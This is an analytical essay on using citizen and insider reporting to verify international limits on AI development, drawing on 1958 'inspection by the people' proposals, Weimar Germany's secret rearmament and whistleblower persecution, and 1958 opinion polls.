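# Citizen and insider reporting as a way to verify limits on AI development

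## What reporting would have to detect, and what it would replace

Societal verification uses reports from citizens, scientists and employees, alongside official inspection, to check that an agreement is being kept. The idea comes from nuclear disarmament. From 1958 onward, a handful of writers proposed "inspection by the people", in which ordinary citizens would report violations to an international authority. The idea has since returned in proposals for international limits on artificial intelligence, largely because some of the activities those limits would forbid are very hard to see from outside.

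Suppose a treaty forbids training AI models above a certain size and researching better ways to train them. Inspectors monitor the large data centres. In one member country, six researchers who used to work at a leading AI company continue this research anyway. They rent an office, buy a small rack of chips through a friend's firm, and spend two years looking for an algorithm that would let a small computer do what used to take a large data centre. From the street they look like any other small software company. The people who could expose them are the six themselves, the friend, and maybe a spouse or a former colleague they tried to recruit.

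### Chips leave traces, algorithms mostly don't

AI progress draws on computing power, data and algorithms, and of these only computing power has much of a physical presence. Companies train the largest models on many thousands of specialised chips, in buildings that need a great deal of electricity and cooling. The supply chain for these chips is also very narrow. TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026, *How to Catch a GPU*). An authority could therefore track new chips from the factory onward, which Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommended over hunting for secret data centres.

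Chips that companies have already sold are a harder problem. Koopmanschap and Barten say satellites can reliably detect sites only down to about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, the Nvidia chips the field uses as a standard unit of computing capacity. They also cite a count by the research organisation Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company but identified the facilities housing only 15% of them. Epoch AI was looking only for large sites, so a determined search would locate more of the chips.

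How easily a cluster of AI chips can be found depends on its size. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a model treaty, with commentary, that would ban unmonitored clusters of more than 16 H100s, about $500,000 worth of chips. Scher and colleagues think that clusters of 10,000 H100s are probably easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and expect serious difficulty below 100.

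Research can use less computing capacity than even that limit. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the algorithmic innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out about half of those innovations with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

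Research matters even if the big clusters stay under control, because better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed to train a model. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. They also calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations, the most that their treaty would allow for any training run. Five more years of research at the same pace would cut the requirement by a factor of 3^5, or 243, so the same 16 chips could produce an equally capable model in about three days. A limit on chips therefore becomes less effective over time unless research is limited too. *The Closing Window* (2026) similarly says that governments that wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably need some restrictions on research.

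However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and Scher notes that several of the most consequential innovations behave differently at small and large scale. The six researchers may find something promising on their rack and then need hundreds of times more computing power to learn whether it works, which would make them easier to notice. Nobody has publicly established how much a shortage of computing power holds back frontier research, so it is hard to say how reassuring this is.

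The supply of people is also limited. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier development, few enough for an authority to know something about them. That advantage may not last, because AI companies are trying to automate research, and a project that replaces engineers with copies of a model also has fewer people who might report it.

For now, though, most of the evidence of forbidden research is in researchers' heads, notebooks and code. An authority can obtain it by watching the researchers or by waiting for one of them to come forward.

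### The case for watching everyone

The best-known argument for surveillance is in philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. As an example, he imagines a world where anyone could build a nuclear weapon from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

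He hypothesizes that if technological development continues, it will eventually produce a set of capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and human motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilization even if they would suffer badly for it.

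Bostrom then arrives at surveillance by ruling out the alternatives. Secrecy fails because somebody else will rediscover the dangerous idea. Controlling materials fails if the ingredients are already everywhere. Punishment does not deter people who don't care what happens to them. That leaves preventive policing, in which a state can monitor its citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction. In his most extreme sketch, everybody wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, software classifies what the wearer is doing, and officers review anything suspicious. He calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1% of global GDP. A state would also have to build the system before an emergency, because construction takes years and a dangerous discovery could spread within days.

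The argument applies uncomfortably well to AI research. A published recipe for building superintelligence on ordinary computers would closely resemble the easy bomb, and six people in a rented office are the kind of small group Bostrom has in mind. But he claims less than people tend to assume. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and whether the benefits of such policing outweigh its dangers. He told the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance".

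The system's dangers lead other people to look for an alternative, and Bostrom names several of them himself. A despotic government could use the system to protect itself from rebellion. An intolerant majority could use it to leave dissenters with nowhere to hide. Building the system but keeping it switched off helps only partly, because whoever takes power later inherits it, which he calls "turnkey totalitarianism".

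Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) raise the same worry on a smaller scale in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, warning that verification without adequate restraint could centralise information and power. One of their safeguards is to limit verification to projects that use thousands of chips for months. That seems sensible, but it means their scheme would not cover the six researchers.

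Another weakness of state surveillance is that the government running it may also be running the forbidden project, in which case the evidence goes to the violator. Bostrom accepts that it is less clear how domestic surveillance would help when states themselves have the incentive to do harm, and for those cases he looks to stronger global governance. Foreign inspectors may not fill the gap. *The Closing Window* notes that a state that keeps them out of its military data centres may also keep them out of its classified research programmes. The people who work inside such a programme already know something about it, which is probably the best reason to take reporting seriously.

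### Who reports, and to whom

An insider is a person who learns of a violation through their own work, such as a researcher, engineer, supplier or official. An insider becomes a whistleblower by deliberately disclosing the violation to someone able to act on it. The friend who bought the chips is an insider, while the landlord who wonders about the electricity bill is an ordinary citizen, whose report can still contribute to societal verification. A reporting channel is the route, such as an office, postal address, website or interview, by which a report reaches the body that can act on it. Reporting is usually contrasted with technical monitoring, which is verification by instruments and records, such as chip tracking, power measurement, network taps and satellite images.

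Reporting can be a form of surveillance, since a state that recruits, pays or obliges people to inform on one another can watch a population about as closely as it could with cameras. In the easy-bomb story, Bostrom imagines informant networks with large rewards operating alongside police raids and continuous digital monitoring. Elsewhere in the same paper, he recommends better whistleblower systems as one of several modest, partial precautions. How intrusive reporting becomes depends largely on who receives the reports and whether people remain free not to make them.

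### Replacing, supplementing, deterring

People who favour reporting can mean quite different things by it, and the evidence that would support one version may do nothing for another.

The most ambitious claim for reporting is that it can replace surveillance, because someone would report a violation even if the state did not monitor researchers. For that to be true, the authority must be able to infer from the absence of reports that there is probably no violation. Baker and colleagues come closest to this position. They count whistleblower programmes among six largely independent layers of verification, and they hold that any one layer, fully implemented, could verify compliance by itself. But they call the effectiveness of whistleblowing unclear, because it depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices.

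The chance that someone reports a secret project depends heavily on how many people know about it. Suppose each of n people who know has a one in a hundred chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report is then 1 − 0.99^n, which is about 99% for a project of 500 people and about 5% for a team of five. The one in a hundred figure is invented, and assuming independence is too generous, since a competent violator picks loyal people and tells them little. Still, the gap is wide enough that an absence of reports should count as much stronger evidence against a large project than against a small one.

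In a more modest version, reporting supplements other methods, and a single tip that leads inspectors to the right building counts as a success. Scher lists whistleblowers first among ways to find covert projects, followed by intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants, polygraphs and sting operations. Under that approach, reporting would not spare researchers scrutiny by the state. Koopmanschap and Barten think that human sources might help to locate chips whose owners are unknown, but they add that smaller sites employ fewer people and leave fewer traces. The sites that satellites miss are therefore also the ones with the fewest potential witnesses.

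Reporting could also deter violations. A government planning a secret programme has to consider that an employee might talk, and it may keep the programme small or drop it even if nobody ever reports anything. Portnoy (1971), in *Arms Control Procedure*, a reassessment of the 1958 idea, thought such effects were perhaps more significant than detection. For AI, Scher guesses that criminalising the research would cut the total effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. He calls the figure speculative and says it depends on credible enforcement. Enforcement would still require someone to discover the violations. The deterrence claim is also the hardest of these to test, because the record would look the same whether a country had never cheated or had cheated without being caught.

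### Portnoy's four conditions

Portnoy wrote while the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating limits on strategic weapons. He advised using reporting only to supplement conventional methods at first, and relying on it more as confidence grew. He also set out four conditions that a reporting system must meet. They are a good test for any real case, and the test is strict because he treated all four as necessary.

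1. *Enough people are willing to report.* Portnoy expected this to be the hardest condition to establish. He doubted that rewards or promises of resettlement could reach people under a hostile government, and put more faith in their believing that the agreement served their own interests and their country's. Take an engineer on a secret state training project who thinks that superintelligence could kill everyone. Her superiors have told her that the rival power is cheating as well. Whether she reports depends largely on which danger she finds more believable.

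2. *They are able to report safely.* There has to be a secure and readily available channel to the authority. A researcher who lives in a guarded compound, and whose employer reads his messages, may be entirely willing and still have no way of getting word out. Portnoy wanted a channel that outsiders could keep testing for interference, and he thought that the ordinary international post might do.

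3. *They are likely to learn of a violation and to recognise it as one.* A technician may see a hall of chips running at full load without being able to tell whether they are serving customers with an old model, which the treaty permits, or training a new one. Compartmentalization, the practice of dividing secret work so that each participant knows only a small part of it, makes this worse. Portnoy was fairly hopeful about research in his own day, because weapons research needed sophisticated facilities and large skilled workforces. He also saw the exception: a "small cabal" might assemble a few warheads that fit in suitcases. Algorithm research on eight chips looks much more like the suitcase.

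4. *The authority can determine whether a report is true.* Portnoy feared a flood of false reports, some from honest people who were mistaken and others from violators trying to exhaust the inspectors. Say that an anonymous message accuses a company of testing a forbidden training method on a single rack of chips. No satellite image could confirm it, and the company could delete the code within minutes. Inspectors would need to get inside quickly and find the experiment logs, and if they found nothing they would still not know whether the message had been false or they had come too late.

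## Informers and the disarmament of Germany after 1919

Germany in the 1920s had treaty limits on its armed forces, foreign inspectors to check them, and many citizens who opposed secret rearmament. But courts imprisoned some of the people who spoke out about it, and paramilitaries killed others.

### What the treaty forbade, and how the Allies checked

The military terms of the Treaty of Versailles came into force on 10 January 1920. They capped Germany's army at 100,000 men and its navy at 15,000, abolished conscription, and banned military aircraft, submarines, tanks and poison gas. Germany could not import or export arms. Veterans' societies and shooting clubs could not train their members to use weapons.

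The Allies sent three control commissions to Germany, for land, sea and air. The German government had to do the disarming while the commissions checked its work (Burns and Urquidi, 1968, *Disarmament in Perspective*, a study for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency). The Inter-Allied Military Commission of Control, under the French general Charles Nollet, had 337 officers and about 700 enlisted men for the whole country. German officials had to give it the locations of arms depots, fortifications and weapons factories. Its officers took delivery of surplus weapons and supervised their destruction.

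The commissions started late, because the treaty took effect almost seven months after Germany signed it. By then hundreds of thousands of weapons had passed into civilian hands, and paramilitary groups had formed and armed themselves. The inspectors also had trouble deciding what counted as war material, since factories made sporting rifles and military rifles, for example, on nearly the same machines.

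German liaison officers caused further delays. Sometimes an officer failed to turn up, which gave the manager of a factory or barracks an excuse to refuse entry. Crowds stoned Allied vehicles at Ingolstadt and Passau in late 1922, although the British general in charge of armaments inspection called these incidents abnormal. When inspectors found a violation, they could not compel Germany to correct it, so they had to ask higher Allied bodies to apply diplomatic pressure or sanctions.

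The treaty required German officials, but not private citizens, to give the commission information. It also gave citizens no right to report and no protection if they did.

### The Feme murders

In August 1920 the German government passed a law requiring civilians to surrender their weapons. Maria Sandmayr, a young housemaid in Bavaria, saw a poster about it and remembered weapons hidden at a former employer's country house. She apparently went to the printer's address on the poster instead of to the disarmament authorities. Her information reached the Einwohnerwehr, the civil guard whose weapons the law was meant to collect. That October somebody strangled her and left her body in a wooded park near Munich, with a note calling her a traitor to her country.

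Germans called such killings "Feme" murders, after the secret courts of the Middle Ages. Most victims were people whom paramilitaries suspected of revealing arms caches or secret units, and many were members of those units. Karl Gareis, a socialist in the Bavarian parliament who campaigned against the Einwohnerwehr, was probably another victim. A gunman shot him outside his home in June 1921, and no court ever convicted anyone of the killing.

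In 1923 the killings spread to the "Black Reichswehr", extra troops whom the army kept off its books by calling them labour detachments. French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr that year over unpaid reparations. Germany responded by refusing to cooperate, which suspended Allied inspections for nearly two years, just as the secret units were expanding.

Totals for the Feme murders depend on which killings historians include, especially from the fighting in Upper Silesia, but the count for political murder in general is firmer. In 1922 the statistician and pacifist Emil Gumbel published a list that attributed 354 political murders since 1919 to the right and 22 to the left. He found that 326 of the 354 had gone entirely unpunished. Someone thinking of reporting an arms cache in Munich could reasonably conclude that the state would not protect her and might make little effort to find her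 killer if she were murdered.

Courts tried some of the killers after a former member of the paramilitary movement described the murders in the Berlin weekly *Die Weltbühne* in 1925. In 1927 a court sentenced Paul Schulz, an organiser of the Black Reichswehr, to death. The state never carried out the sentence, and he benefited from an amnesty in 1930.

### The treason trials

Journalists who reported treaty violations faced prosecution for treason. In 1925 about 80 soldiers drowned while crossing the river Weser during an exercise. Berthold Jacob wrote in a pacifist paper that some of the dead were short-term volunteers, which the treaty forbade. In 1928 the Reichsgericht, Germany's supreme court, sentenced Jacob and his editor, Fritz Küster, to nine months' detention each. The judges rejected the argument that exposing illegal conduct could never harm the state.

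The best-known case followed a March 1929 article in *Die Weltbühne*, which Carl von Ossietzky edited. The article, by Walter Kreiser, described military aviation work hidden inside civilian organisations. The defence pointed out that some of this was already in the minutes of a parliamentary budget committee. The court heard the case behind closed doors, and in November 1931 it sentenced both men to 18 months in prison.

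Kreiser fled to France. Ossietzky stayed and began his sentence in May 1932, and an amnesty freed him that December. The Nazis arrested him two months later and held him in concentration camps, where his health collapsed. He received the Nobel Peace Prize for 1935 and died in 1938, still under guard. In 1992 Germany's Federal Court of Justice declined to reopen his case.

The Reichsgericht held that a secret could deserve protection even if the activity behind it was illegal. A citizen who wanted the law kept could go to the responsible German authorities but never to a foreign government. That rule might be defensible where the authorities are honest, but in this case the army was breaking the treaty, and the courts gave great weight to its judgment about secrecy. Kreiser and Ossietzky had told the German public rather than a foreign government.

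### What the Allies learned, and what they did about it

Reporting probably mattered least for large stocks of weapons, which inspectors could count. By August 1921 the Allied military committee at Versailles reported that Germany had cut its army to 100,000 men and its weapons stocks to treaty levels. Burns and Urquidi note that most Allied complaints in 1920–22 concerned missed deadlines. They also say that, according to research on captured German documents, the commissions uncovered all the significant violations of those years. They caution that people who violate treaties may not write documents for historians to find. It is hard to say how many of the commissions' discoveries began with a tip from a German.

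Insiders were more useful for revealing activities that left little for inspectors to count. The clearest example is the army's cooperation with the Soviet Union, much of which took place on Soviet territory, where the control commissions had no authority. General Hans von Seeckt, the army's commander, wrote in September 1922 that even the German government should have no official knowledge of the negotiations.

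The cooperation became public in December 1926, when the *Manchester Guardian* reported it and the Social Democrat Philipp Scheidemann then spoke about it in parliament. He described secret funds, aircraft production in Russia and shipments of munitions to the port of Stettin. Deputies on the right shouted that he was a traitor, and the government lost a vote of confidence the next day. The Allies had just agreed to withdraw the military control commission at the end of January 1927, and they kept to that date.

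So the disclosure brought down a German cabinet but did not keep the inspectors in Germany for even an extra month. The League of Nations, which was supposed to take over supervision, never carried out an inspection there, and nobody demanded one. When Kreiser's article appeared in 1929, no inspectorate remained to follow it up.

The response was weak partly because the Allies had disagreed from the start about how to interpret German violations. At the San Remo conference in April 1920, the British and Italian prime ministers, David Lloyd George and Francesco Nitti, thought Germany was mostly unable to comply on time, while their French counterpart, Alexandre Millerand, thought it was cheating. The heads of the military commission's three branches also disagreed. One saw good faith in the German government, another saw deliberate delay, and the third saw a real effort to reduce the army.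 At Boulogne that June, the French general Ferdinand Foch wanted to accuse Germany of "bad faith", but Lloyd George had the phrase changed to "lack of goodwill".

Insiders could have been especially useful here because an officer ordered to hide rifles could reveal that a delay was deliberate, which a count of the rifles would not show. But by 1926, better evidence of intent was unlikely to change much. Britain and France were trying to settle their relations with Germany, and the treaty's main sanction was the occupation of German territory. The concluding volume of *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968) observes that some Allied governments, particularly Britain's, often considered this punishment too drastic for the violation, and increasingly ignored it. An informer could therefore risk prison or death to prove a violation that the Allies had little wish to act on.

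### How Gumbel carried the case into the disarmament debate

Prosecutors investigated Gumbel himself for treason over his writing on secret military organisations, and Heidelberg University withdrew his right to teach in 1932. He later settled in New York. His paper "Disarmament and Clandestine Rearmament under the Weimar Republic" appeared in a volume edited by the Columbia University engineer Seymour Melman.

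In *Inspection for Disarmament*, Melman (1958) used the German case to work out what a secret arms programme needs. It needs a core of people willing to take personal risks for a cause, and support from a substantial part of the population and from a government, or something like one, to shield them. They also have to learn how to make illegal work look ordinary. In Germany, the organisers hid weapons in hollow walls and stored packaged arms on the railways by keeping them moving as freight. Gumbel thought that extensive illegal production required the complicity of at least part of a government. Seeckt's memo is consistent with the complicity of only a part, since he was hiding the programme from his own ministers.

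Melman concluded that a programme with this kind of support could often evade inspectors who checked only products, materials and machines. Inspectors would also need information from the people doing the work, and this need became a main argument for his proposal of inspection by the people. He found public support for reporting in opinion polls in 1958, and believed that such support could have frustrated German rearmament.

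The German evidence makes that last claim doubtful. By Melman's own account, part of the population was hostile to the rearmament. The Social Democrats were the largest party in parliament for most of the 1920s, and there was an active pacifist press. Many people sympathised with reporting, but those who reported had no safe way to do it and no court that would take their side.

### Did reporting fail because the treaty was imposed?

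The most common explanation is that the victors forced the treaty on Germany, so much of the public saw anyone who helped to enforce it as a traitor. This explanation has considerable merit. Melman says that the German public viewed any help to the Allied inspectors as betrayal. RealClearHistory's *Weimar's Secret Rearmament* (2018) attributes public support for the violations to resentment of the treaty's one-sided military restrictions, reinforced by impoverishment during the great inflation.

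Portnoy's 1971 article quotes *Disarmament in Perspective*, which found that among arms agreements made between 1919 and 1939, imposed treaties were violated but negotiated ones were relatively free of violations. The amount of inspection made no meaningful difference. Versailles had elaborate controls and many violations, while the naval treaties among the major powers had no formal control agency and few known violations.

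I would not put much weight on this comparison, however, because it counts violations that somebody detected.

Nobody systematically looked for breaches of the naval treaties, and at least one serious breach went unnoticed. Under a naval agreement with Britain, Germany declared the battleship *Bismarck* at 35,000 tons when it displaced more than 41,000.

The comparison also rests on few cases. The imposed peace treaties all bound the losers of one war, and the negotiated naval treaties suited their members because all of them wanted to save money. Japan left the naval system when its leaders came to value empire more than saving money. Imposed terms did not always fail. Germany carried out the vital military conditions of the 1918 armistice, with minor exceptions, at a time when the Allies could easily have resumed the war.

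Negotiated treaties do not necessarily protect people who report violations, even if imposed treaties invite more violations. None of the interwar naval treaties called for citizens to report violations, so there is no group of reporters to compare with the Germans. The Reichsgericht's rule about loyalty would have applied equally to a treaty that Germany had freely signed. Portnoy noted that both the United States and the Soviet Union severely punished the disclosure of national security information, and they were then negotiating as equals. An AI treaty that every member had willingly joined would still need to override such secrecy laws.

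The one-sidedness of the Treaty of Versailles may have mattered more than the way the Allies obtained Germany's signature. In 1919 the Allies promised to open negotiations on a general reduction of armaments, but those reductions did not follow. A German who reported an arms cache was helping to disarm her own country while its neighbours kept their weapons, which made it much easier for the army and the courts to call her a traitor.

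## The 1958 proposal for "inspection by the people"

Seymour Melman envisioned a disarmament agreement that would bind every major power and subject them all to the same inspection. An engineer who reported a secret weapons plant would then be enforcing a rule that her country's rivals also had to obey, whereas the Germans who informed in the 1920s were enforcing limits that Germany's rivals did not share.

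Melman turned to ordinary people because his technical advisers kept finding things that inspectors could miss. He had asked specialists to search the components of a long-range missile for points that an inspector could watch. Some were promising, such as gyroscopes, which very few factories could machine precisely enough for missile guidance. But rocket fuels often came from common chemicals, and many firms could have built a solid-fuel engine. The specialists also found no reliable way to check whether a government had declared all the weapons it already owned. Workers, engineers and soldiers would know about much of what inspectors could miss, so Melman proposed that the inspectorate ask them.

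Lewis Bohn, an American arms control analyst, independently reached much the same idea and called it "non-physical inspection". Bansak (2012) explains that Bohn and others sought evidence in what people knew, rather than in facilities, chemicals or seismic signals. *Psychological inspection* (1960), a paper from the American research institute RAND, likewise proposed looking for violations in people instead of places, as a supplement to physical inspection. In *Whose Nuclear Test*, Bohn (1963) considered the case of a nuclear test ban. The physicist Leo Szilard had envisaged a role for citizens in verification as early as 1946, according to *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (2023), the report of a Princeton workshop.

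### How people would report

Melman wanted the agreement to give every citizen an explicit duty to report violations. Bohn suggested that each country pass a law making it a crime not to report them. But the government responsible for enforcing this law might also be running the secret programme. Portnoy expected that people who faced contradictory orders from their government would mostly do nothing, especially if changed circumstances seemed to justify the violation. Still, someone on trial for treason might have been able to argue that the law required the report, a defence Ossietzky did not have.

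Szilard was more interested in getting people out. In *The Voice of the Dolphins* (1961), a book of political fiction, he imagined offices where a person could walk in with his family, make a deposition and receive asylum. He also suggested rewards. Bringing the family makes sense because the police could punish relatives who stayed behind. But Portnoy's doubts about rewards and resettlement apply here, and the police could watch the office door.

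Other proposals were meant to avoid that visible trip. Bohn wanted telephone offices throughout each country, so that callers could remain anonymous even if the state tapped the lines. The Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung called on scientists to design a transistor radio, free to every household, that could send and receive on the international authority's wavelength. Another writer of the period, whom Portnoy cites, wanted the authority to interview prominent scientists and engineers regularly. A scientist who attends a routine interview does not single himself out as disloyal, but such interviews reach only people whose names the authority already knows.

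Melman preferred the post, which inspectors would test by constantly mailing letters and packages from all over the country to the authority's published address and checking whether they arrived intact. He suggested using the chemistry of inks, papers and adhesives to make tampering easier to spot. If letters disappeared or arrived opened, the inspectorate would know somebody was interfering with the mail.

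Test letters would probably reveal censorship, provided that the censor cannot tell them from real ones. If the state removes at random 5% of the letters addressed to the authority, the chance that 100 test letters all get through is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. A censor could instead intercept mail only from the town with the secret factory, so the inspectors would have to post test letters there too. Even then, the test would not show whether writing to the authority is safe, because it would not detect police who photograph envelopes and then let them through.

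Portnoy chose the post because he thought the other channels all intruded on national sovereignty more than necessary. He added that a government caught suppressing reporters would be giving evidence of a violation, and that the authority could make informal spot checks. Melman's plan also asked for guaranteed radio and television time and newspaper space, so that the inspectorate could explain the agreement and describe what to look for. To make this acceptable, Portnoy offered each government a veto over messages to its people. That seems a serious concession, since a cheating government could block the messages that would help its workers recognise what they were making.

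### Would somebody talk?

Melman expected reports partly because building a missile force would involve so many people. He estimated that a country would need 200 to 400 large missiles to devastate another large country. An intercontinental missile cost about $2 million to produce, and an hour of labour cost about $5 including overheads, so each missile took 400,000 hours of work, or 200 person-years. The whole force would therefore take 40,000 to 80,000 person-years. Each missile also had 20,000 to 30,000 parts, which people had to make, test, pack, move and store. Melman argued that if even one of these people defected, the programme's existence would be revealed.

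This estimate probably overstates the number of potential witnesses. Melman divided the cost of a missile by the cost of labour, so he counted the people who generated the electricity and produced the raw materials, including miners who would have no idea that their ore was going into a missile.

Melman himself noted that even people inside the factory might not know what they were making. Many American firms already had staff work on components without telling them what the finished product was, and the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, used this compartmentalization extensively. An advocate of reporting had argued that no government could keep every potential reporter out of the manufacture of a V-2, a fairly simple rocket with more than 80,000 parts. Portnoy answered that it matters more how many of the people involved would recognise that they were contributing to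 a violation.

Suppose again that each person who understands the project has an independent one in a hundred chance of reporting it. If 8,000 people understand it, a report is practically certain. If the organisers divide the work so that only 40 of the 8,000 understand it, the chance falls to 1 − 0.99^40, or about one in three.

Melman and Portnoy hoped to narrow this gap by teaching people the signs of a violation. The inspectorate would publish lists of suspicious processes, machines, tolerances and accidents, and Portnoy suggested advertising them in technical journals. Melman also wanted governments to declare every site where they kept work confidential, for whatever reason. Secrecy at an undeclared site would then be suspicious, and a worker could report it without understanding the product. Declaring sites is probably the better remedy, because a machinist who makes one bearing for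 a gyroscope may see nothing that appears on a published list.

The argument is harder to make for a large conspiracy whose members all understand and support the project, because even thousands of potential informers are not much use if they want it to succeed. Melman described such a conspiracy in his own book. Under British rule, the Jewish underground army in Palestine ran a network of secret arms workshops for about twenty years, some with more than a hundred workers. The British searched houses under curfew and inspected roads and ports, but found no more than 1% of the illegal arms. Former organisers told Melman that they knew of no proven British agent in their ranks. They had some reason to flatter their own side, but the workshops kept operating.

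Melman accepted that fear might also keep people silent under a government that regularly terrorised its population, even if they resented the programme.

Small conspiracies are the other main exception. Melman recruited three groups of civilians, which he called evasion teams, to devise ways of beating the inspectors. They judged that complicated weapons would be very difficult to produce in secret. One team thought the best chance was to hide weapons while the inspection system was still coming into operation, and Melman agreed. Hiding a finished missile takes far fewer people than building one. The same team described weapons that as few as six men could operate.

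Melman replied that six men could not fight a military campaign, so they would need support from part of the population. That answer is reasonable for a weapon that takes an army to exploit, but it is much less reassuring for six AI researchers, who could use or publish what they found without one.

How much a small conspiracy matters also depends on what the agreement allows. Portnoy considered a freeze that would leave each superpower with more than 1,000 nuclear launchers on land and more than 500 under water. Upsetting that balance would take a great many more weapons, and he thought many thousands of citizens would know about them. But if an agreement abolished nuclear weapons altogether, three or four hidden warheads could be decisive. Reporting therefore gives countries less assurance under more ambitious agreements, even though they would want more.

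### What people told the pollsters

In March 1958, interviewers asked 3,629 people in six countries about the idea. William Evan, a sociologist at Columbia University, designed the survey for Melman's book. The second question was whether people favoured making it each person's duty to report secret attempts to make nuclear weapons and missiles. The third was whether they would themselves report such an attempt to the local office of a worldwide inspection organisation.

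| Country | People interviewed | Favoured a duty to report | Would report personally |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,610 | 73% | 80% |
| Great Britain | 1,000 | 54% | 50% |
| France | 287 | 74% | 63% |
| West Germany | 282 | 86% | 73% |
| India | 250 | 71% | 63% |
| Japan | 200 | 80% | 83% |

The samples varied in quality. In Japan, 43% of respondents were college graduates. The Indian poll covered only two states and Delhi, and just 61 of the 250 people interviewed were women. Evan acknowledged these problems and also warned that the questions were novel and hypothetical, so people may not have held their opinions strongly.

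Among scientists and engineers, 84% were willing to report a violation, compared with 69% of other people. Melman and Portnoy both thought this mattered because scientists are likely to know about a violation. But there were only 51 scientists and engineers across all six countries. If most were American, the difference may largely reflect the greater willingness of Americans in all occupations to say yes.

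Portnoy mainly criticized the wording of the last question, which asked what people would do if they knew that "someone" in their country was secretly trying to make forbidden weapons. It is unclear how many respondents took "someone" to include their own government or a person acting with its authority. A respondent who pictured a criminal gang could promise to report it without any conflict of loyalty.

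Some of Evan's other results fit this suspicion. More Americans said they would report a violation (80%) than favoured creating the inspection organisation (70%). Evan found that many of them commented on a citizen's duty to obey the law. He also surveyed a group from the American Legion, a veterans' organisation that stressed patriotism and military preparedness, and 59% said they would report a violation. It is hard to believe that most of these veterans meant they would inform an international body about secret work by the US government.

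Melman argued that if only half of the people who said yes followed through, that would still be massive support. But the relevant people are those a government would pick for a secret programme, and it would not pick them at random. The 20% of Americans who did not say yes were enough to staff many weapons plants.

Galtung surveyed Norwegians in 1964. Portnoy reports that an "overwhelming percentage" favoured inspection by the people and were willing to take part, but he gives no figures. Norway had no nuclear weapons, so Norwegians may have found it even harder than Americans to imagine their own government breaking an agreement.

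Nobody had comparable data for the Soviet Union, and Melman and Portnoy disagreed about what to expect there. Melman thought that if Soviet citizens remained unable to dissent without serious reprisals, inspection would have to depend almost entirely on the inspectors. Portnoy saw no reason to assume that Soviet scientists were less willing to report violations than Western ones. He cited other writers who thought that more people might report in an autocracy, and he pointed to a strong Soviet tradition of popular participation in law enforcement. Melman seems closer to the truth, because Portnoy's argument doesn't address what would happen to people who were willing to report, and the Soviet tradition mostly had citizens helping the state against one another.

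### Khrushchev says yes

In September 1960 a scientist asked the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, whether he would agree to have the whole population act as inspectors and report disarmament violations to an international agency. Khrushchev solemnly accepted on behalf of his government and said, "I am ready to undersign such a proposal at any time." Portnoy quotes the exchange from the New York Times as evidence that the Soviet Union might not reject the idea.

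Khrushchev's agreement is weak evidence, because he was answering a question from an audience and had no text to sign. The question left out the plan's difficult details, such as whether a Soviet engineer could write to foreigners without going to prison, who would protect him afterwards, and whether inspectors could follow up what he told them. Khrushchev also risked nothing by agreeing, because there was no disarmament agreement for anyone to violate. The severe Soviet secrecy laws were still in force when Portnoy wrote more than a decade later.

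Portnoy concluded that the only accurate way to learn how governments would respond to the proposal was to make it. By 1971, he wrote, politicians and academics had almost completely ignored it since its first years. Bansak attributes the loss of interest to the intensifying Cold War and the arrival of reconnaissance satellites, and *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* also cites American worries about spying. A government could use satellites to watch the other side without its permission and without inviting its own citizens to reveal secrets. The idea remained marginal until the physicist Joseph Rotblat revived it in 1992.

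### Portnoy's three steps

Portnoy returned to inspection by the people because satellites could not monitor every stage of a weapon's life, which he divided into research and development, testing, production and deployment. Instruments were good at detecting tests, and satellites could see most deployments, but no plausible number of inspectors could search every building that might house a laboratory or a production line. He hoped people would help detect research, development and production. An early report would also give other countries more time to respond, and governments are easier to persuade to give up a weapon before they have spent billions on it.

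Reports are useful only if someone can sort them, and Portnoy complained that earlier advocates had noticed this problem without trying to solve it. He feared that a flow of ambiguous accusations would cause one international crisis after another until the agreement collapsed. He looked to the European Commission of Human Rights as a model because it received complaints from individuals against their own governments.

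The Commission had received over 4,600 applications since 1953. It rejected about 4,400 of them, or 95%, without asking the accused government to comment, and roughly 150 more after hearing from the government concerned. That left 53, many of which raised the same issue. Only about 18 cases, or around one for every 250 applications, went on to the Committee of Ministers or the European Court of Human Rights.

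Portnoy's version for arms control would also have three steps:

1. *Screening by the rival power.* The authority passes a report about one country to the representatives of its adversary. The adversary compares the report with what it knows from national technical means and espionage, and decides whether to take it further. Portnoy hoped that most reports would end here.
2. *Confrontation.* The accused country sees the report and has to explain itself. It may submit documents and, where necessary, allow an inspection on site.
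3. *Sanctions.* These follow if the country cannot or will not show that it has complied, or refuses to correct a violation that it admits.

The European figures are encouraging about workload but less informative about accuracy, since the number of rejected applications doesn't show how many deserved a hearing. A mistaken rejection could also matter far more in arms control, where a single true report might concern a hidden nuclear force.

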